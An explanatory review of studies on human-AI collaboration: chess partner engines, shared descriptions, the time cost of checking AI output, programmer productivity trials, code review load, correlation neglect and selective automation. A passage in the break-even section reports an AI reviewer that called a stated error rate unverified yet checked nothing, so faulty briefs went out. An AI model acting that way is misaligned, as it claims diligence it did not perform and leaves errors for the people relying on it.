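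Chess players often copy a computer's recommended move and then don't know how to follow it up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using two versions of chess that pair a strong player with a weak one. In one, a coin flip before every move decides which teammate plays it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong teammate names a type of piece and the weak one decides which of those pieces to move and where.

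The standard strong player was Leela, an engine that plays far better than any human. The weak player was Maia, an engine that here imitated fairly weak human players on an online chess site. The researchers built three new strong engines that took Maia's likely moves into account. Each new engine teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia.

All three new engines won more than they lost in both versions. The best engine in the coin-flip game took 66.5% of the points, counting a draw as half a win, but only 14% against Leela at ordinary chess. Another won about 60% in hand and brain but scored only 0.5% against Leela alone. A team made up only of Maia scored about 40%, so being weak or humanlike was not enough to win.

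The most successful coin-flip engine made slightly worse moves than Leela but led its weak partner to make better ones. On average, each of the engine's moves reduced the team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21.

Part of that second gap arose because the engine steered games into positions where the other side's weak player was likely to blunder, which made that player lose about 1.4 points on its next move. The engine also helped its own partner, but the overall scores overstate how much such an engine could help a person with a task that has no opponent.

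No people played in these games. When the researchers swapped in imitations of 23 individual players, the engine's typical score dropped to 53.3%, and its team clearly beat Leela's with 18 of them. When the weak partner was a different kind of engine, about as strong as Maia but with a different style, engines trained with Maia lost. So a partner has to suit a player's style as well as their skill. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), a later experiment, had people play hand and brain, but always with the same humanlike engine, so it doesn't show whether they would do better with one built to suit them.

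### Two ways of describing the same picture

Something similar happens in conversation. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had one player describe ambiguous figures made of simple shapes so that their partner could pick the right one from a grid. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one of each. They played 50 rounds with the same ten figures, swapping roles each round.

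| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

People quickly settled on short comparisons such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list triangles and their positions. Either approach worked between partners of the same kind, but in mixed pairs GPT-5 often failed to adopt the short names people suggested. Two copies of GPT-5 did well together, much like the self-play cooks, which also worked best with copies of themselves.

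Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as brief as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Accuracy improved, but mixed pairs still did much worse than pairs of people. Imitating a human style evidently doesn't make an AI interpret an arrangement of triangles as people do, for example as an ice skater. The experiment can't separate a different way of interpreting pictures from difficulty in seeing them, and the researchers ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, so newer models may do better.

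### Should AI reason more like people?

One response is to make AI more humanlike, so that people can tell when it is likely to fail. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues for giving AI more of the abilities behind human thought, such as common sense and awareness of its own limits. It predicts that these future systems will make fewer mistakes, and that people will be able to anticipate and correct the ones they do make. The paper does not test this prediction on teams.

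The opposite approach keeps the AI different from people and focuses on making it strong where they are weak. Some of the evidence for this comes from Hemmer and colleagues, whose specially trained image classifier helped real people more than an ordinary one did.

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) compared the two approaches on photos of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated the human decisions using data from a pilot study, and the simulated people were 65.1% accurate on their own.

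| What the AI was designed to do | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Be as accurate as possible | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Make the team as accurate as possible | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switch between the agreeing AI and the one for unsure cases | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Teams with the agreeable AI did worse than the person alone, while teams with the AI that specialised in people's weak spots achieved complementarity. Amin and colleagues favour switching between the two, which gave the best team score. However, that team scored 7.5 points below its AI alone, so it did not achieve complementarity, and letting the AI decide would have been better.

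These results depend on the simulation's assumption that people ignore the AI whenever they are confident and, when they are unsure, follow it only as often as it agreed with them on the confident cases. Real people don't always do this. In Kovach and colleagues' photograph experiment, even very confident people responded when the AI contradicted them. Agreeing with people to win their trust could also do harm by confirming mistakes they are already confident about.

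The game experiments don't clearly favour either approach. In Overcooked, it helped AI partners to practise with imitation humans, but it also helped them to practise in thousands of kitchens with no human data. In chess, the most humanlike partner lost. The successful partners all played in ways that still worked when their teammate played imperfectly. An AI can be flexible in this way without reasoning like a person.

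It isn't clear how far these findings carry over to professional work. Players in these games had to act within seconds or without consulting each other, and they shared a single goal with an immediate score. A doctor or lawyer can usually ask an AI for its reasons and take time to think, but may not find out for months whether the advice was right. The Overcooked studies also compared AI partners with one another, not with a person or an AI working alone, so they can't show whether the teams achieved complementarity. The coin-flip chess game is perhaps closest to real work when a person has to take over something an AI has half finished, such as a computer program.

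Outside games, experts can sometimes judge where an AI will fail even if it reasons differently. *SciPredict* (2026) asked LLMs to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on experiments that human experts considered easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own ratings of difficulty and feasibility were a poor guide to their accuracy. The experts' ratings therefore make the models' errors easier to anticipate, but the models were weakest where the experts also expected to struggle, which is where a team most needs help.

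Knowing when an AI will fail doesn't always improve a team's results. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) revisits an earlier attempt to teach people an LLM's weak spots that had not made them more accurate when working with it. In a new user study, teaching helped people predict whether the LLM would succeed on a given question, on a task where it had not improved the team's accuracy. A person may correctly decide not to trust the LLM and still be unable to solve the problem alone.

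## What does working with an AI cost in time and effort?

Integration cost is the time and effort a person spends asking for AI output, reading it, checking it and repairing it. If these steps take more time than the AI saves, the person would have finished sooner alone. Knowing that an AI may be wrong helps only if the person has time to check its output. Most experiments so far have scored accuracy and ignored how long people took.

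### Where the time goes

The costs arise in roughly this order:

1. Framing the request. The person has to describe the task, including background they have never had to put into words.
2. Waiting and switching. They wait for the output, or start something else and later have to remember where they were.
3. Reading. AI output is often longer than what the person would have written.
4. Checking. They compare the output with its sources, test it or work through the reasoning.
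5. Repairing. They correct the faults, ask again, or give up and do the task by hand.
6. Coordinating. Colleagues, clients or patients have to read, review and use the result, and some of them find faults that the person missed.

Coordination takes up other people's time, so the person using the AI may not notice it.

Groups of people lose time in similar ways. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group could achieve and what it does achieve, and traced it to poor coordination and reduced effort. Both occur with AI, and the fact-checkers who did less of their own research when GPT-4o gave confident answers were reducing their effort as people in groups often do. But reading and checking an AI's work can easily take longer than writing it, because an AI needs only minutes to write a long report that might take a colleague days.

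### A break-even example

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes alone. With an AI, asking takes 3 minutes and checking takes 12, and each faulty draft takes another 60 minutes to repair. If *q* is the share of drafts that are faulty, then:

- Average time with AI = 3 + 12 + 60*q*
- Average time saved = 30 − (15 + 60*q*) = 15 − 60*q*

| Faulty drafts | Asking and checking | Average repair time | Total | Time saved |
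|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 min | 6 min | 21 min | 9 min |
| 25% | 15 min | 15 min | 30 min | 0 min |
| 30% | 15 min | 18 min | 33 min | −3 min |

Repair takes longer than the original task here because the person has to work out how far a fault has spread and then undo it. Someone who instead discarded every faulty draft and did the task by hand would lose only 30 minutes each time, and the AI would save time as long as fewer than half its drafts were faulty. So knowing when to give up on a draft can matter as much as the AI's accuracy.

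Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes alone. If asking an AI for a draft and checking it takes 15 minutes, the person can work at most twice as fast with the AI, however good its drafts are.

### The incentive to skip checking

In this example, skipping the check saves the user time but can increase the total time spent. Someone who accepts every draft spends only 3 minutes per task and seems to save 27 minutes instead of 9. But 10% of the results now contain a fault. If each fault takes up five hours of a client's or colleague's time, that adds an average of 30 minutes per task. The total is then 33 minutes, compared with 30 without AI, but the person who skipped the check sees only the 27 minutes saved.

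Checking isn't always worthwhile, though. In this example, it takes 12 minutes per draft and cuts the time lost to a faulty draft from five hours to one, so it saves time on average only if more than 5% of drafts are faulty.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that any claim about time saved should come with a count of the additional errors that escape. Dividing the first by the second gives what the paper calls the break-even defect cost. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error costs less than 600 minutes to deal with later. In the example above, skipping the check saves 27 minutes and lets through a fault in one task out of ten, so it pays only if a fault costs less than 270 minutes. (This assumes that the person makes no mistakes when working alone.)

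Lijo also models how long a sensible person would keep checking. The chance of finding an existing fault within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute of checking is less likely to find a fault than the one before, so at some point it is better to stop. Suppose a fault takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, but 600 if it is missed. The person should then stop when the share of drafts with an undetected fault falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%.

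The share of final results that are faulty doesn't depend on how good the AI is. The person checks for longer when 20% of drafts are faulty than when 2% are, but in both cases 0.85% of the final results are faulty. A better AI speeds up the work but doesn't make it more accurate until the AI's own fault rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worth the time.

In this model, trusting the AI too much loses more time than trusting it too little. Someone who believes that a frequently wrong AI makes only a tenth as many errors as it does spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but the errors they miss turn that saving into an overall loss of 33.5 minutes. Someone who believes it makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only about 7 minutes, through unnecessary checking.

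The paper tests part of this model in an experiment whose reviewers were AI models, so it provides no direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs with nine figures each. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Claude could look up each figure in the companies' filings. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each missed error.

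In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. The reviewer caught every error when Lijo told it the true rate. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time estimates in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of trouble. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

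Someone who wants to stop checking therefore needs good evidence of the fault rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the 5% threshold in the earlier example, they would have to check 59 representative drafts and find no faults.

### Checks that could not reveal the fault

In the AI experiment, errors escaped only when the reviewer didn't look at the relevant figures, but people can look and still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code by itself. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a fault that the required tests didn't catch. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

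The table follows the 71 tasks with a hidden fault and a recorded outcome.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. They nearly always made an additional check, but about half of these checks could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

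Participants were usually confident even when they left the fault in place, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks. They finished these tasks in 5.8 minutes on average, compared with 10.8 when they fixed the fault, so judging by speed alone would favor the faulty work. Part of that gap is the time it took to make the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more faults.

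Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The share of faults fixed also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. In the second half, their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often.

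A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

Dissanayake and colleagues chose faults that would pass the tests, so people probably miss a smaller share of faults in ordinary work. Still, an ineffective check can take more time than it saves. Suppose the check in the break-even example caught only 40% of faults. At a 10% fault rate, each task would take 15 minutes for asking and checking, plus an average of 2.4 minutes for repairs and 18 for escaped faults. The total would be 35.4 minutes, compared with 33 without the check.

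### Programmers who felt faster than they were

Most measurements from real work come from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

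| | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI slowed the developers down (95% confidence interval for the slowdown, 2% to 39%), but they thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

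Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share writing code and looking things up, but this didn't make up for the new work. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half of the developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand.

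Framing was also hard because these developers knew a lot that nobody had written down. One said a line of code had to stay because of an unusual case involving older data, and that this kind of context was very hard to give the model. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best, which fits this explanation.

AI slowed the participants down, even though they were free not to use it. Becker and colleagues suggest that they used it too much because they believed it was helping.

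The size of the slowdown is uncertain. When Lijo reanalysed the data by total hours instead of the typical task, the slowdown was 24%. With a method better suited to such a small group of developers, the interval around the original 19% estimate just included zero. Each developer did each task only once, so the data can't be used to determine the share of tasks on which AI helped, which could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

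Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers from the original experiment now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

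The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to today's tools. But the gap between felt and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, which are now very favourable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. When asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

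The time AI saves on a task can overstate how much it helps overall, because people may use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may add little to the project.

### More code for other people to review

A developer who works faster can create more work for colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts).

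Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI with colleagues whose use didn't change. They attribute a rise of about 50% to individual use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so they can't tell how much of it was due to AI. They also didn't assign AI use at random, and they are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

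The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers weren't doing less, despite these percentages. For every 100 changes before, there were 310 afterwards, so the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, roughly as fast as the number of reviewers. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

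The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did follow-up fixes. This is reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

When developers used AI, output rose by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. This difference may help explain the result of the METR trial, whose projects were about ten years old on average.

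AI-written code can also make more work for the people who review or finish it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. Scientific American reports that some engineers have to help colleagues finish incomplete AI-written software, and that low-quality AI submissions take up open-source maintainers' time.

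The benefit also shrinks between writing code and releasing a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools, matching each with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

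| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. Any value below 1 means that more output from the first stage can't fully replace work at the next, so even unlimited code would increase finished software by only a limited amount.

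Human bottlenecks are a plausible explanation, but other factors could contribute. A release can contain any number of changes, so developers might be putting more into each one. The researchers also can't measure software quality directly. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Many of the new apps may not be very good, or people may need longer to find them.

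### Clinics and offices

There is less evidence outside software, and much of it concerns older models. Lijo summarises several studies of office work. In one, by Noy and Zhang, people finished writing tasks in 40% less time with AI and got better marks. In another, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants also worked faster and better with GPT-4 on tasks it handled well.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 would struggle with it. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who used GPT-4 after some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more mistakes per hundred tasks, so using AI was worthwhile only if fixing a mistake took less than about 47 minutes.

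Review also limits how much time AI can save on longer office tasks. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess the finished work. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviewed every draft and redid the other 61% from scratch, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Even if fixing faults took no time, it would go only about 3.6 times as fast. The roughly 100-fold speedup over experts in OpenAI's announcement counts only the time its models take.

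In medicine, AI sometimes makes the work better but slower. In Goh and colleagues' trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case.

Several health systems have tried using AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. With the drafts, the physicians spent more time reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were significantly longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use, and the time savings were inconsistent.

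However, many clinicians felt that the drafts made their work easier. In the pilot described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians' scores for workload and emotional exhaustion improved even though reading and writing times didn't change, which suggests that editing may be less tiring than writing. Some developers in the METR trial also said that working with AI took less effort, so people may have good reasons to use it even when it doesn't save time.

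## What happens to the team as the AI becomes more accurate?

A more accurate AI usually makes the team more accurate, but it also makes complementarity harder to achieve. In the 100-question example from the first section, the person alone got 70 right and the AI alone got 80. Suppose a new version of the AI gets 92 right and the person still gets 70.

| Who is right when working alone | Old AI | New AI |
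|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 67 |
| Only the person | 10 | 3 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 25 |
| Neither | 10 | 5 |

The person follows wrong advice in 60% of the cases where only they are right, so they correct 4 of the old AI's mistakes but, on average, only 1.2 of the new one's. For the team to beat the AI alone, the person has to correct more mistakes than they add by rejecting correct advice they needed. This means rejecting less than 20% of that advice with the old AI (4 of 20) and less than 4.8% with the new one (1.2 of 25).

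In the original example, the person rejected 40% of the AI's advice. If they reject the same share of the more accurate AI's advice, the team's score rises from 76 to about 83. The team now outscores the person alone by 13 points instead of 6, but it trails the AI alone by almost 9 points instead of 4.

It helps a little if the AI improves only on questions that the person also gets wrong. Suppose it learns to answer all 10 questions that neither could answer before. It then scores 90, and the person could still correct 10 of its mistakes. But the person also has more good advice to reject, so the limit still falls to 13% (4 of 30).

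### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can even make a person less accurate if it mostly repeats what they already know. Someone who treats two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence counts that evidence twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model of yes-or-no decisions to work out when this matters. It uses four quantities:

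- Capability is how much evidence the person or the AI has, which determines how accurate each is alone.
- Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.
- Trust is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value.
- Awareness is how well the person allows for the overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

Suppose a person has 40 equally useful clues and is right 76.0% of the time. An AI has 10 such clues and is right 63.8% of the time. The person trusts the AI fully and adds its evidence to their own. If all 10 of its clues are new, the person has 50 clues and is right 78.5% of the time. If the person already had 9 of the 10, they gain 1 clue and count the other 9 twice, and their accuracy falls to 75.1%.

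Double counting lowers accuracy because errors in many clues tend to cancel out, but they cancel less well when some clues count for more than others. In the model, accuracy depends on the total weight of the clues divided by the square root of the sum of their squared weights.

| | Total weight | Sum of squared weights | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 63.8% |
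| Person alone | 40 | 40 | 6.32 | 76.0% |
| Together, no overlap | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 78.5% |
| Together, 90% overlap | 50 | 68 | 6.06 | 75.1% |

A person who saw only the AI's overall estimate would score just 76.1%, even if they allowed perfectly for the overlap between its evidence and their own, because so little of its evidence would be new to them.

The general formulas below are for a person who ignores overlap completely. *H* and *A* are the capabilities of the human and the AI, *t* is trust, *s* is overlap, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

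- Person alone = Φ(√(*H*/2))
- AI alone = Φ(√(*A*/2))
- Team = Φ((*H* + *tA*) / √(2*H* + 2*t*(*t* + 2*s*)*A*))

The example uses *H* = 1, *A* = 0.25 and *t* = 1. With the same 90% overlap, a person working with an AI that is right only 56% of the time would be right 75.7% of the time. Improving that AI to 63.8% would make the team slightly less accurate, because a stronger AI gives the person more evidence to count twice.

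### When distrust protects people

Someone who gives the AI's evidence less weight also gives less weight to the repeated part. If the person in the example gave it a weight of 0.285 instead of 1, they would be right 76.0% of the time at 90% overlap, the same as without the AI. But with no overlap, when all the AI's evidence is new, the same weight would reduce their accuracy from 78.5% to 77.3%.

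Kong and colleagues consider a person who ignores overlap. They prove that capability, overlap and trust together determine whether the person, the team or the AI does best. The person alone does best when *A*/*H* is below (*t* + 2*s* − 2)/*t*. The AI alone does best when *A*/*H* is above (2*t* − 1 + √((2*t* − 1)² + 8*ts*)) / (4*ts*). The team does best in between. The table applies these limits to a person who is 76.0% accurate alone.

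| Overlap | Trust | Person alone does best if the AI's accuracy is | AI alone does best if its accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | – | above 95.6% |
| 10% | 0.285 | – | above 83.3% |
| 50% | 1 | – | above 81.6% |
| 50% | 0.285 | – | above 78.7% |
| 90% | 1 | below 73.6% | above 76.8% |
| 90% | 0.285 | below 65.0% | above 76.4% |

At 90% overlap, the advice of an AI that the person distrusts makes them less accurate only if the AI is much weaker than they are. However, at every level of overlap, distrust also means that the AI alone overtakes the team sooner as its accuracy rises. In this model, advice makes a person less accurate only if the AI is less accurate than they are, so distrust no longer protects them once the AI is more accurate.

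If there is any overlap and the person ignores it, a sufficiently capable AI will do better alone than the team. A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, however capable it became. In the model, the team falls behind because people combine evidence incorrectly, and these mistakes do more harm to its performance as the AI improves.

A more capable AI's knowledge doesn't necessarily overlap less with people's, either. If the AI picks up clues about a subject at random, someone who knows 60% of all the clues will on average know 60% of the AI's, however many it has. To reduce the overlap, developers would have to train the AI specifically on what people miss, as Hemmer and colleagues did with their image classifier.

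### What people did with a stronger and a weaker AI

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, the dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. They used 2,199 answers from 315 people, all from conversations in which the AI recommended a definite answer. People were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with an AI.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
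|---|---|---|
| Answers compared | 1,160 | 1,039 |
| AI's recommendation right | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person right with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| AI wrong, person's final answer right | 51 | 74 |
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 89 | 66 |

With Llama, people corrected slightly more answers than they spoiled, a difference that could be due to chance. With GPT-4o, they had fewer mistakes to correct and spoiled more right answers, so the team did worse than the AI.

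The 100-question example depends on people treating a better AI just like a worse one, and here they apparently did. When Kong and colleagues compared cases in which the same team members were right, people were about equally likely to finish with the right answer whichever AI they had. The AIs' different abilities explained about 93% of the difference in how much they helped, although the estimate is imprecise (68% to 148%). Each person worked with only one AI, so they could not compare the two. People who use an AI for months might adjust more.

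Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). This means treating an answer that is 99.5% likely to be right as if it were only about 82% likely. They call this undertrust, but people may have been unable to tell how reliable the answer was. The researchers measured the AI's reliability by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts, which the participants never saw. Their statistical model assumes that the AI's reply conveys this reliability, but the replies often don't show how likely they are to be right.

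Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, the person's or the AI's. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real people, and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than people, perhaps because people could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes.

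An interface that encouraged people to trust GPT-4o would probably gain less than the 2.6 points. The rule relied on how often GPT-4o had answered each question correctly, which nobody can calculate without an answer key.

There is little sign that double counting caused the shortfall with GPT-4o. The researchers' preferred estimates of the overlap were 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. A different method gave much higher figures, 48% and 37%, but even these are too low for advice to make people less accurate in the model. The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, but they can't show how well people allowed for overlap, because one method estimated awareness at 0.3 and the other at 1. So although distrust can protect people in the model, it probably didn't protect anyone in this experiment.

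### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

If people handle a strong AI's advice badly, one solution is selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and a person decides the rest. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in their fact-checking experiment, where people judged whether statements were true or false using probabilities from GPT-4o.

In the first stage of the experiment, people did better than the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. The best plan is therefore to give people the statements in that range, about 45% of the total, and let the AI decide the rest.

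The researchers used these results to predict how well five designs would work, then tested them on about 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each design.

| Design | First-stage prediction | Second-stage result |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
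| People decide everything with the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything with one of three broad estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. Selective automation therefore achieved complementarity in the second stage, by 1.6 percentage points, whereas people who made every decision with the AI's help did slightly worse than the AI. (The 73.5% in the table is a first-stage result, since everyone in that stage worked this way.)

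Most of the predictions were close. People working without AI did better than expected, probably because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also easier for people. Participants who saw GPT-4o's estimate for every statement did worse than those in the first stage. They also worked faster, possibly because they had more statements to judge.

Showing people the AI's estimate on the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. An estimate near 50% gives little information, so seeing it could hardly help. The team gained by dividing the work, and the person and the AI barely had to collaborate on any single statement.

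Selective automation also saved time. People who saw the AI's estimate and decided every case themselves spent about 45 seconds per statement. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement across the whole set, or 16 seconds if they didn't see its estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that even the best possible combination of people's probabilities and the AI's would be right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than selective automation achieved.

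Routing by confidence worked less well for Xu and colleagues, who gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, and for Shi and colleagues, whose ways of combining answers added little on average to the better single source. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, so they had a good chance of settling statements where the model's confidence was low. In Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, people usually failed too on the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest. Agarwal and colleagues also had almost 42,000 statements with known answers, which they used to match the AI's estimates to how often statements were true.

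### Replacing GPT-4o with a 2026 model

The experiment took place in 2024. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They collected Sol's estimates for 5,000 of the statements but did not run a new experiment with people. They assumed that people would do as well with a given estimate from Sol as they had with the same estimate from GPT-4o.

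| AI | AI alone | People decide everything with its estimate | Selective automation | Share decided by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would add almost nothing. Calculated from unrounded figures, the gain from selective automation over the AI alone falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of the statements left to people are near the edges of the range, where people and the AI do about equally well.

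If people made every decision, a better AI would raise their accuracy from 74.1% to 83.0%. But they would go from slightly more accurate than the AI to 3.4 points less accurate, the same pattern as in the 100-question example.

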